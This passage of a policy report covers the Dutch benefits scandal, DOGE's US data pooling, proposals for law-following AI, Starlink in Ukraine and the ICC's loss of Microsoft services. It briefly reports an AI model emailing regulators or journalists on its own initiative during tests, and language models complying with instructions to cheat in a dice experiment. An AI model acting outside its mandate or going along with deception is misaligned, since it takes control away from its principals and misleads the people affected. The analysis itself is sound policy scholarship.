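The Dutch government pays parents childcare benefit in advance, and parents pay a share of the cost themselves. The tax administration's benefits office ran the scheme and later checked whether parents had paid their share. If a parent received €12,000 in benefit but could prove she had paid only €900 of her €1,000 share, the office reclaimed all €12,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reclaimed a small part. The office also refused ordinary repayment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence, so a missing receipt could lead to years of debt.

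The office believed the law required this all-or-nothing rule, and the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, agreed for most of the 2010s. In 2013, a scandal over Bulgarian gangs who had collected Dutch benefits led MPs and ministers to demand a crackdown on fraud.

That year the benefits office began using a model trained on past applications to score new ones for the risk of error or fraud. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand, but the software did not show them why an application had scored highly. Until October 2018, one factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the tax administration €2.75 million.

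People, rather than the model, selected some of the victims. In 2014 an anti-fraud team stopped payments to more than 200 families because it suspected the childminding agency in Eindhoven that they used. The families and their lawyer objected from the start. Sandra Palmen, then a legal adviser at the benefits office, concluded in a March 2017 memo that the office had acted culpably and should compensate them, but her superiors set the memo aside. The National Ombudsman publicly reached much the same conclusion that August, but he could only recommend compensation, and the office did not pay.

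Reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL, working alongside the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, turned the affair into a national scandal. From 2018 they obtained documents that the ministry had been reluctant to release. In October 2019 the Council of State reversed its own case law and allowed proportionate repayment. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the tax administration, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law.

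Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet admitted responsibility for the affair by resigning in January 2021, but hardly anyone lost power as a result. His party came first again in the election two months later, and he stayed in office.

### The SyRI ruling

A court reviewed another Dutch system, System Risk Indication (SyRI), before it could do damage on this scale. SyRI let public bodies combine records on work, tax, benefits, debts, housing and much else to flag people who might be committing fraud. A 2014 law authorised it, and local authorities used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. The people it flagged were not automatically told.

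Civil-rights groups, a trade union federation and two writers sued in 2018. On 5 February 2020 the district court of The Hague held that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state may use new technology against fraud. However, the government had refused to disclose the risk model or its indicators, so neither the court nor the people whose data the system used could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The court ruled that the law lacked adequate safeguards and had no binding effect. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

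Secrecy had protected the Australian government at the tribunal, because people could not contest a calculation that nobody explained to them, but the court in The Hague counted it against the Dutch government. The claimants could also challenge the whole system without first finding someone it had wrongly flagged. But the ruling covered only SyRI, not the tax administration's separate model.

### Compensation in the Netherlands in 2026

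About 69,600 parents had applied for redress by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a government progress report in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch official gazette. Each parent recognised as a victim receives at least €30,000. In answers to the upper house of parliament, the Eerste Kamer (2026), the government said that about 60% of recognised parents had received this minimum and that the average was about €40,400. It had paid over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, which at that average implies roughly 42,000 recognised parents.

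The newspaper NRC reported in June 2026 that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 of those parents as victims (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). The estimate comes from seven sources close to the assessments, and NRC also saw internal emails and memos. If the estimate is right, nearly half the recognised parents were not entitled to compensation. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

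Parents who lost more than the standard payment covers can claim further damages. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling many of these claims was finishing about 300 a month in September 2026 and needed to reach at least 675 to meet the government's end-of-2027 target. Sandra Palmen, whose memo the benefits office had set aside nine years earlier, gave parliament those figures as junior minister.

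Money cannot repair some of the harm. Courts placed children of some affected families in care, and the government promised to review those cases but was not doing so as of September 2026, according to EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026). On 25 November 2026, the district court of The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Eight days later, three MPs put questions to the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026), so the state's obligations may still grow.

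Australia refunded its debts faster largely because it had made the same error in each case. Officials could find every debt that depended on averaging and cancel it without asking what each person had done. Dutch parents had lost money for many different reasons. Their government could assess each case slowly or make a flat payment that was bound to reach some of the wrong people, and it ended up with both delays and misdirected payments.

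### How long correction took

| | Robodebt | Childcare benefits | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning | November 2014, internal advice | 2014, families' objections | 2014, official advice on the draft rules |
| First finding against it | Early 2017, unpublished tribunal decisions | August 2017, National Ombudsman | February 2020, court ruling |
| Halt | November 2019 | October 2019, when the court dropped the all-or-nothing rule | February 2020 |
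| Time from warning to halt | 5 years | About 5 years | About 6 years |
| Remedy | Refunds from 2020, damages until at least 2028 | Payments of €30,000 from 2021, further damages until at least the end of 2027 | The law lost its effect |
| Check that stopped it | Courts | Press and MPs, then the court that had upheld the rule | Court |
| Checks that failed | Ombudsman, tribunal, Cabinet | Highest administrative court, parliament until 2018 | Parliament, which passed the law |

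The Dutch figure is a minimum, because the benefits office had reclaimed whole years of benefit from some parents well before 2014.

Ombudsmen and courts each succeeded in one country and failed in the other. Australia's ombudsman cleared Robodebt even though it was unlawful, while the Dutch ombudsman identified the injustice in his country's scheme but could not make the government act. Two court cases were enough to end Robodebt, but the highest Dutch administrative judges approved the rule that ruined families. Neither country could have relied on a single good watchdog, and both governments continued for more than two years after being told they were wrong.

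Courts can act faster than they did on Robodebt. Carney recalls *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 case in which Australia's High Court took only months to rule against the government's refusal to pay unemployment benefit to school leavers over the summer. The Robodebt cases came late partly because the department avoided a ruling whenever it could.

### Automation, law or ministers

Australia's law was sound. It required officials to use people's actual fortnightly income, and officials had been advised that averaging income was unlawful. The 2015 trial versions relied on the same averages even though people did much of the work, so the error did not originate in the software. Blame belongs mainly to the officials who hid the legal problem and the ministers who defended the scheme after its failures were public.

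Yet the scheme could hardly have harmed so many people without automation. The expected savings depended on removing staff, and a department paying officers to examine every file would have had to choose its cases carefully. The shortage of staff had been an unplanned limit on the state, and Rozenshtein expects AI to remove similar limits from law enforcement.

Dutch law, as the benefits office and the Council of State interpreted it, was much more to blame than the risk model. A caseworker applying the all-or-nothing rule by hand would have ruined the same family. The model helped decide which families faced that rule, and its use of nationality meant that foreigners were affected more. Ministers and MPs were also at fault because they had demanded severity and were slow to ask whom it was harming.

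The two affairs also give some evidence on whether officials act as a check. Australia's former compliance officers telephoned people and employers and caught mistakes before they became debts, without needing to defy anybody. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the online phase. Removing the officers ended that routine correction and removed the people best placed to notice that the same mistake kept recurring.

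Dutch officials remained involved in the process, but this helped very little. They could not see the reasons for a risk score, the highest court had endorsed the harsh rule, and a colleague's written objection had no effect. Human reviewers need the facts of the case and the authority to decide it differently, and a government can keep reviewers without giving them either. US agencies that are automating casework could make the same mistake.

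The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australian departments tell people when they automate decisions and publish the rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. Carney argues that the reforms since then have restored ways to correct individual errors but would still leave the workings of a new scheme secret. He doubts that, under the checks that existed before the reforms, anything short of a change of government would have ended a lawful program with all of Robodebt's other faults. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule partly supports his view, because parents who went to court generally lost as long as the Council of State held the rule to be lawful.

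## The US executive: pooled federal data and automated administration

US federal agencies have traditionally kept their records on people separate. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) holds tax returns, the Social Security Administration holds earnings histories and birth details, and the Treasury runs the systems that pay the government's bills. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has opened many of these systems to a small group of its appointees and joined some of the systems together. Courts have found parts of this unlawful, but as of December 2026 they have undone little of it.

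### How DOGE gained access

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) by executive order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. It was a White House unit rather than a real department, and Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, led it for its first few months. The order placed a DOGE team in every agency and told agency heads to give DOGE access to all unclassified records and computer systems, as far as the law allowed.

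Two senior officials who resisted soon left their jobs. David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, retired after a dispute over the payment systems. Michelle King, the acting head of Social Security, stepped down in February after refusing DOGE staff the access they wanted, and the White House replaced her with Leland Dudek, CBS News reported. That month the American Constitution Society, a liberal lawyers' group, warned in *A Unitary Executive on Steroids Threatens to Crush the Constitution* (2025) that control of the payment systems could let a president withhold money that Congress ordered the Treasury to pay.

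A second executive order, on 20 March 2025, directed agencies to eliminate "information silos" by sharing and consolidating their unclassified records. In April the IRS agreed to confirm immigrants' addresses for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the deportation agency. ICE asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and the IRS matched about 47,000 of them. In November 2025 a federal judge found these transfers probably unlawful and blocked further ones.

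### The joined databases

The best-documented product of this policy is a system for checking voters. Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE) is a 40-year-old database through which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) checked whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. In May 2025 DHS linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let state officials search it in bulk. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that, by the government's count, SAVE then checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as possible noncitizens.

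Some of those people were citizens. Social Security records often still list people as foreigners after they have naturalised. The Washington Times (2026) reported that a quarter of the voters SAVE flagged in Travis County, Texas, had already proved their citizenship. The county's true error rate may be higher, since other flagged voters may have been citizens who had not yet shown proof. CREW, a watchdog group that represents the people suing over SAVE, writes in *Lawsuit challenges Trump administration's illegal national citizenship database* that one wrongly removed voter could not vote in the 2026 Texas primary.

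CREW also alleges that the immigration service has built a "data lake" combining tax, Social Security, health, labour and voter records. A separate presidential order requires DHS to compile a list of citizens for each state. In August 2026, the Supreme Court let that work go ahead during an appeal (*Trump v. California*).

Palantir, whose software lets a customer's staff search separate databases as one, supplies much of the software used for immigration enforcement. In April 2025 ICE gave it a contract worth about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system for choosing whom to deport and tracking each case. In January 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that another Palantir tool for ICE puts possible targets on a map, opens a file on each person and scores how reliable their address is. By May 2025, according to the *New York Times*, at least four federal agencies were using Palantir's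 Foundry platform. Palantir denies building a master database and says its customers control their own data. Even if both statements are true, a risk remains, because a government whose agencies all use the same platform can easily join their data later.

### Why Congress kept the databases apart

In the 1960s, officials proposed a national data centre that would hold every agency's records on each person, probably filed by Social Security number. Public outcry led to hearings and eventually to the Privacy Act of 1974. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan recounts the Act's history in the ruling against SAVE, *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

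The Act forbids agencies from disclosing a person's records without consent unless an exception applies. One exception covers the agency's own employees who need the record for their work. Another covers a "routine use", which must be compatible with the agency's purpose in collecting the information. An agency that wants to use records in a new way must publish a notice, take comments for at least 30 days and inform Congress. A 1988 amendment requires a written agreement before agencies match their records by computer, and states that it does not authorise a national data bank. The Act protects only citizens and permanent residents, so many of the people ICE looks for cannot rely on it.

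Keeping agencies' records separate also made them harder to misuse. An official who wanted to search an opponent's tax, health and immigration records once needed help from people in several agencies, any of whom could ask why. In a pooled system, the same search may need only one login. Separation also limited the harm from errors. An outdated citizenship entry did little harm while Social Security used it to run pensions, but it can stop someone from voting once states use it to check the electoral roll. Robodebt went wrong in a similar way, by using an accurate yearly total to draw conclusions it could not support.

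Keeping records apart makes it harder to detect improper payments, which federal auditors estimated at $162 billion in the 2024 financial year. Comparing databases is a good way to find some of them, and the Privacy Act allows this if agencies follow its procedures. Judge Ellen Hollander, who heard the Social Security case, accepted that fighting fraud was in the public interest but objected to "how they want to do the work", as quoted in OPB's *Judge blocks DOGE access to sensitive Social Security data* (2025).

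### The lawsuits

Unions and a retirees' group sued over the Social Security records in February 2025. Judge Hollander blocked DOGE's access with a temporary order on 20 March and replaced it with an injunction in April. On 6 June the Supreme Court suspended the injunction during the government's appeal. According to SCOTUSblog's *Social Security Administration v. American Federation of State, County, and Municipal Employees*, three of the nine justices would have left the injunction in place.

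In April 2026 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction. The majority held that the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm because they might later win damages or a permanent order, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). The possibility of damages offers people little protection, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that Privacy Act damages cover only financial losses, and someone whose file an official has merely read can seldom prove any.

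By then the government had admitted that it had given Hollander false information. Democracy Forward's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Their Motion to Lift Stay* (2026) describes several untrue sworn statements by Social Security's leaders and repeated breaches of her March order. The Jackpot's *DOGE Improperly Shared Social Security Data*, which summarises a Justice Department filing, reports that DOGE staff shared data for ten days through an outside company's server that the agency had not approved, and that the agency could not tell what they had put there. One team member had also signed a voter data agreement with a political group that hoped to overturn election results in some states. The appeals court's majority nevertheless judged the injunction on the original record. In dissent, Judge Robert King argued that it should have used the corrected one.

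Hollander let the plaintiffs start gathering evidence. The government argued that the case was moot because Social Security no longer had a DOGE team (*Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay the Court's April 14 Order*, 2026). In June 2026, she refused to withdraw her order (*AFSCME v. Social Security Administration*, 2026). *The Untold Saga of What Happened When DOGE Stormed Social Security* (Hager, 2025) found that key members of the DOGE team had taken permanent jobs at the agency, including as its top technology officials.

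A New York court has gone further in a case about the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which holds records on tens of millions of federal workers, retirees and job applicants. On 20 October 2026, 21 months after the disclosures began, Judge Denise Cote ruled that OPM had broken two provisions of the Privacy Act by opening its files to DOGE. She also found no evidence that OPM had opened them in order to modernise technology. Trujillo (2026), in *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful*, writing for a group that supports the plaintiffs, notes that OPM had already withdrawn the access and that Cote has not yet decided on a remedy.

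In June 2026, Sooknanan ruled that the expanded SAVE system violated the Social Security Act and the Privacy Act, and set it aside. An appeals court refused to suspend her ruling, but on 25 September the Supreme Court suspended it until the appeals are over, in *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026). The majority reasoned that her order hindered the individual checks on voters that federal law allows before the midterm elections. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that the majority had ignored the citizens who might lose their registrations. Federal law bans mass removals from the voter rolls in the 90 days before a federal election, but that period ended with the November vote, and the Supreme Court's order remains in force.

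In August 2025 the Fourth Circuit overturned an order that had kept DOGE from records at the Treasury, the Education Department and OPM, citing the Supreme Court's Social Security order (Sandiford, 2025, *Federal appeals court gives DOGE access to sensitive data at several agencies*). In a case about the Labor and Health departments, a judge ruled for neither side in March 2026 because the parties still disputed whether DOGE's people counted as agency employees (Bloomberg Law, *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status*). If they did, the Privacy Act's exception for employees might cover them.

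| Records | Access or use began | First court order against it | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Security, opened to DOGE | February 2025 | March 2025 | Injunction gone, no final ruling, plaintiffs gathering evidence |
| OPM, opened to DOGE | January 2025 | 2025 | Unlawful (October 2026), remedy undecided |
| Labor and Health, opened to DOGE | Early 2025 | None | Facts in dispute |
| SAVE, linked to Social Security | May 2025 | June 2026 | Unlawful, but usable during the appeal |

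Judges reacted much faster in the United States than in Australia, where people waited years for a ruling on Robodebt. But the first US orders did not stay in force, and DOGE had finished most of its work at OPM before a court ruled on whether that work was legal.

### Insiders, inspectors and Congress

Much of what the public knows came from people inside the agencies. In August 2025 Charles Borges, then Social Security's chief data officer, alleged that DOGE had copied a file on more than 300 million people to a cloud server without independent oversight. The agency replied that the data was secure. In June 2026 another former senior official alleged that the administration had discussed recording millions of living people as dead to press immigrants to leave the country (Bramwell, 2026, *Whistleblower Alleges Social Security Records Targeted in Immigration Push*). Social Security had already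 recorded about 6,000 living immigrants as dead in April 2025. People listed as dead can lose wages, benefits and bank accounts without a hearing.

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside each department, were in a poor position to investigate because Trump had dismissed about 17 of them in his first week. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. In September 2025, Democratic staff on a Senate committee published a report criticizing DOGE's data practices, but the minority party cannot force officials to testify.

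### AI in federal decisions

None of the systems in the lawsuits needed advanced AI. Federal officials have used language models for other decisions, and several of those models made basic mistakes.

- **Contracts.** ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and marked more than 2,000 as unnecessary. It put the value of about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The department cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts on the list, although officials said that staff reviewed each one.
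- **Regulations.** The *Washington Post* reported in July 2025 that the housing department had used a DOGE tool on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee said the tool had wrongly marked some passages as going beyond the law.
- **Recruitment.** NBC News reported in January 2026 that ICE had used AI to pick out recruits with police experience, who could take a shorter course. The tool picked people who merely had the word "officer" on their résumés, such as compliance officers.
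- **Immigration.** In March 2025 Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to search the social media accounts of foreign students for grounds to revoke their visas. It has published no error rate, and nor has ICE for its address scores.

These errors were crude enough for staff to catch. Better models make fewer of them, so over time accuracy will probably matter less than who instructs the models.

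### What officials do that software might not

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes what the country could lose if AI agents replaced many federal employees. It starts from the hypothesis, which Rozenshtein had argued before, that advances in AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts unless policy prevents it.

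Their main concern is that AI may not refuse unlawful orders. An employee may refuse out of conscience, because the law protects people who do, or for fear that a later administration will prosecute. An AI system has none of these reasons unless somebody builds in a substitute. The Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib became public because people disclosed them, and such leaks would stop because engineers will design government AI to keep secrets. AI can also act faster than a court can issue an order, so people would have to seek compensation afterwards instead of stopping the harm. If an AI agent acts online without identifying itself, its victims may never learn that the government was responsible.

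DOGE's first year supports the points about disclosure and speed better than the one about refusal. King's refusal delayed access only briefly, because the White House could replace her with someone who agreed. Refusal restrains a president when many people must cooperate, but copying a database takes only a few. Disclosure mattered more, since insiders revealed the cloud copy and the plan to list people as dead. The argument about speed looks sound, because even human staff using ordinary software moved faster than the courts.

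By default, AI may be less discreet than O'Keefe and colleagues expect. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that Claude Opus 4 sometimes emailed regulators or journalists in tests where it found evidence of serious fraud and had been instructed to act boldly. But a government buying AI would surely ask its supplier to remove this behavior.

### Building AI to obey the law

O'Keefe, Winter and others have proposed "law-following AI", agents that developers train to refuse unlawful actions even when the person in charge orders them. The idea would work best where the law sets a clear test. For example, DHS launched the expanded SAVE without the public notice that the Privacy Act requires. A law-following system could have looked for the notice, found none and declined to connect the databases.

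It would have helped less with Social Security. After 6 June 2025, DOGE could cite a Supreme Court order allowing its access, although the legality of that access was still unresolved. The executive branch also has its own lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind agencies in practice. A system that accepted those opinions as law would refuse only what the president's lawyers had already found illegal. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform.

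In *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, O'Keefe (2026) concedes that the law will always have loopholes, that clever AI will be good at finding them, and that exploiting one is by definition legal. He therefore wants Congress to examine individual systems as well as write general rules.

### Approval by Congress

Under O'Keefe's proposal, Congress would first ban AI from a list of sensitive government functions, which might include criminal investigation, prosecution, domestic intelligence and the use of troops at home. A president who wanted to use AI in one of them would submit a description of the system, its safeguards, its test results and its permitted users. Congress would negotiate changes and then pass an ordinary law approving that deployment. Officials who used an unapproved system could face criminal penalties, as could suppliers who knowingly helped them.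 Testing would not need approval, nor would some narrow, less capable systems. A new office under Congress's control would provide technical expertise.

The argument for O'Keefe's rule is that the Senate already confirms department heads, and an AI system that does most of a department's work matters at least as much as its head. The rule would also keep the ban in place when Congress is deadlocked, whereas deadlock now leaves the president free to act. Statute matters here because, as DiNapoli points out in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), most current restrictions on federal AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which a president need not follow.

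O'Keefe acknowledges the objection that a gridlocked and unpopular Congress may judge technical questions badly and stop the government from using good tools. His approval rule would also probably not cover SAVE, which matches names and numbers and needs no advanced AI. To close that gap, Congress would have to cover pooled data as well as the models that search it.

### Several suppliers, and damages

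Buying AI from several companies, as Forethought recommends for militaries, guards against a bad supplier but does much less to protect citizens from the government, which can choose whichever company objects least, as the Pentagon tried to do in its dispute with Anthropic. Suppliers have even less power to restrict how the government uses a model once they have published its weights. In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an interview with the law professor Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein recalls reports that DOGE had set up Meta's Llama 2 to process emails in which federal workers listed their week's achievements. Meta could not have withdrawn the model, because it had already published the weights.

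O'Keefe and colleagues also ask whether citizens should be able to claim money when the government violates their rights using AI. Federal employees are already seeking damages under the Privacy Act. Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit By Fed Workers Allowed to Move Forward* (2026) reports that a judge let one group's claim proceed in March 2026. The Act sets a minimum award of $1,000 for deliberate violations, but the Supreme Court has limited it to people who can prove actual loss. If Congress removed that condition, unlawfully opening a database of 20 million people could cost the government $20 billion. A liability that large would get agencies' attention, though taxpayers would pay it rather than the officials responsible.

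### Company rules and tests of obedience

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude absolutely forbids the model to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. It compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation was needed for past power grabs, and tells Claude to refuse to help with one even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec, as of late 2025, rules out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance, and says the company will not let its models erode participation in civic life.

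These rules address almost exactly the loss that O'Keefe and colleagues describe, but companies can change them, and Anthropic's do not fully cover models it trains for specialised uses. The rules also apply most clearly to an open coup, whereas a government pools data through many small tasks, such as linking two tables or removing an access limit. A model given only one task at a time may have no reason to refuse.

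Evidence on obedience is not very reassuring. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Köbis and colleagues had people delegate the reporting of die rolls, for which higher numbers paid more, to other people or to language models. When the instructions plainly called for cheating, the models complied far more often than the human delegates did. Explicitly banning cheating in the instructions reduced this more than general ethical reminders did. Those models are now old, and lying about dice is very different from persecuting opponents, but the experiment does compare people and machines directly.

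### The case for a more obedient bureaucracy

Many people would welcome some of this change. Voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and unelected officials can quietly obstruct it. Rozenshtein quotes President Truman's prediction that his successor Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from his desk and "nothing will happen". Rozenshtein argues that a model vetting officials' work for the president would only have to represent him better than the current chain of memos and meetings does. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI could cure many faults of the bureaucracy, and some of them want it to have a large role.

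Goldsmith doubts that such a system could replace internal debate, which sometimes brings out facts the president did not know. Rozenshtein admits that Trump's unstable preferences are hard to train on, but he expects AI to do better on routine matters that no political appointee is watching.

The democratic argument is weakest for routine matters. Rozenshtein estimates that perhaps 99% of what the executive branch does, by volume, is deciding individual cases, such as claims for disability benefits or applications to immigrate. Congress, which voters also elected, set the rules for these decisions. Software that applied those rules quickly and consistently would make government more responsive. If the software instead decided claims by predicting what the president would want, a disabled worker's income could depend on who had won the last election.

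## Starlink in Ukraine and Microsoft's cut-offs: companies that can withdraw a public service

A government can lose a service overnight if a foreign company runs it. Ukraine's army has relied on SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet since 2022. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, which tries people for war crimes and genocide, relied on Microsoft for services such as email until 2026. A government that rents a closed AI model depends on its supplier in much the same way.

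### How Starlink works and why Ukraine needs it

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service, which had more than 4,000 satellites in low orbit by June 2023, according to Defense News (2023). The user's terminal, a small dish, exchanges data with a satellite overhead, which usually relays the data to a ground station connected to the internet. Each terminal identifies itself to the network, so SpaceX can refuse to serve one terminal, every terminal in an area, or any terminal that moves too fast. It has used all three methods in Ukraine.

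Just before the invasion in February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat, another satellite network that Ukraine's army used. Russian attacks then destroyed much of the communications network on the ground. Ukrainian troops now use Starlink to direct drones, gather intelligence and communicate where they have no other secure network (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Starlink also makes drones harder to jam.

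SpaceX had little formal obligation to keep the service running. Defense One's *Pentagon Buying Musk's Starlink for Ukraine* (2023) describes 20,000 terminals as donations from the company, although governments and private donors paid for many of them. In September 2022 SpaceX told the Pentagon it could not keep funding the service, and later said it had "never intended" Starlink "to be weaponized".

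### Crimea and Kherson

In the first of two disputed events that autumn, Ukrainian sea drones heading for the Russian fleet in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had secretly told engineers that night to turn off coverage near the Crimean coast (Snopes, 2023). Musk replied that the regions in question "were not activated" and that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout*.

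Isaacson then corrected his account, writing that the Ukrainians had thought coverage reached Crimea, and that when they found it did not, they asked Musk to enable it and he refused. In a second post, which KTVZ quotes, Isaacson said he had mistakenly thought Musk made the policy that night, but Musk now said he had only reaffirmed it. The *Washington Post*, which had published an extract from the book, issued a correction saying that Musk had "already disabled" coverage within 100 km of the coast, according to KRDO. Musk's own account differs slightly, since he denied having disabled anything.

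In every version, a businessman decided whether a country at war could carry out an attack. Musk later said that US sanctions barred Starlink from Crimea without government approval, and that he would have obeyed a presidential order to switch it on. If so, the American president could have overruled him, but Ukraine's president could not.

The second event is more serious because it involves switching off a service that troops were already using. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had ordered a senior engineer in California to cut coverage in areas including Kherson during Ukraine's counteroffensive in September 2022. Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory* (2025) attributes this to three people familiar with the order. According to RBC-Ukraine, staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and the shutdown probably affected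 some Russian-held areas too. Brovko, in *Reuters*, says that drones and artillery units lost their connections, which disrupted a plan to surround Russian troops at Beryslav. Ukraine still recaptured the city of Kherson on 11 November.

SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate. The report's sources are anonymous, but its account is detailed and does not depend on Isaacson's, so his mistake about Crimea is no reason to doubt it. If it is true, the public did not learn of the order for almost three years, and no legislature or court could examine it while it mattered.

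### What the Pentagon's contract changed

On 1 June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink services for Ukraine, but it withheld the cost, length and terms of the deal. In July the *New York Times* reported that the deal covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where in Ukraine they worked. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Gets US Contract to Expand Ukraine's Access to Starshield* (2024) puts the number at 3,000 by December 2024, all with access to Starshield, an encrypted military version of the service.

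For those terminals, the contract moved the decision from Musk to the US government. This helped Ukraine only while the US government supported it. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised cutting Ukraine off from Starlink if it refused a deal over its minerals. Musk called the report false. In March he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off, and then promised never to do so. The Pentagon contracts did not cover most of Ukraine's terminals, so their users had to rely on this promise, which Musk had made on social media.

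### Cutting off Russian troops

SpaceX does not sell Starlink in Russia, but by 2024 Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals that intermediaries had bought abroad and registered under other people's names. At the end of 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, the troops began attaching terminals to attack drones that could hit targets up to 80 km behind the front. This seems to have prompted Ukraine and SpaceX to act.

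The Insider reports that they first blocked terminals moving faster than 90 km/h, which stopped the drones. On 2 February 2026 Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist. Soldiers registered their terminals through the army's battlefield software and civilians through public service centres. SpaceX cut off unregistered terminals on 5 February, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute.

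Fedorov called the result a "catastrophe" for the Russians and said that assaults had stopped in many areas. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate, and a source in Ukraine's General Staff claimed only that attacks had decreased in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also judged that the block was weakening Russian strikes on supply lines. Some Ukrainian units also lost service because they had not registered their privately bought terminals in time, according to UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working*.

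The whitelist gave Ukraine's government a formal role in deciding who could connect, which it had lacked in 2022. But SpaceX still operates the network and could ignore the list.

### The prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the ICC's prosecutor, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*, an article from the news site Justice Info, explains that American companies that serve a sanctioned person risk heavy fines, and that the individuals responsible risk up to 20 years in prison. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider.

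Microsoft said that it had been in contact with the ICC throughout the process that led to "the disconnection of its sanctioned official", and that it had never suspended its services to the court. Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told British MPs in February 2026 that the ICC had made the decision. When one MP objected that Khan had lost his account because Microsoft had to follow the sanctions, Milward accepted that Microsoft had followed them but said that the ICC controls its own users' accounts, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026).

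Microsoft's and the Associated Press's versions of events are probably compatible. The ICC may have disabled Khan's email account itself because Microsoft could not lawfully keep serving him. If so, Microsoft is right that it did not cut off the court, but an American order still stopped a prosecutor in The Hague from using his email. None of the ICC's roughly 125 member countries had a say in that order.

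The court relied on American companies for much more than email. In 2022 it signed a five-year, $2.5 million contract with Relativity, a Chicago company whose software stores and analyses evidence, and it kept other evidence with a company in Boston. The sanctions slowed the prosecutor's office for several months while staff worked out what they could legally do, but investigations continued. By December 2025, the sanctions covered eleven officials.

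The ICC announced in October 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. By 25 September 2026 it had stopped using Microsoft's software, according to Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026). Two weeks later the United States sanctioned the whole court. *'Piece by piece'* (Quell, 2026) reports that American companies have six months to end their business with the court.

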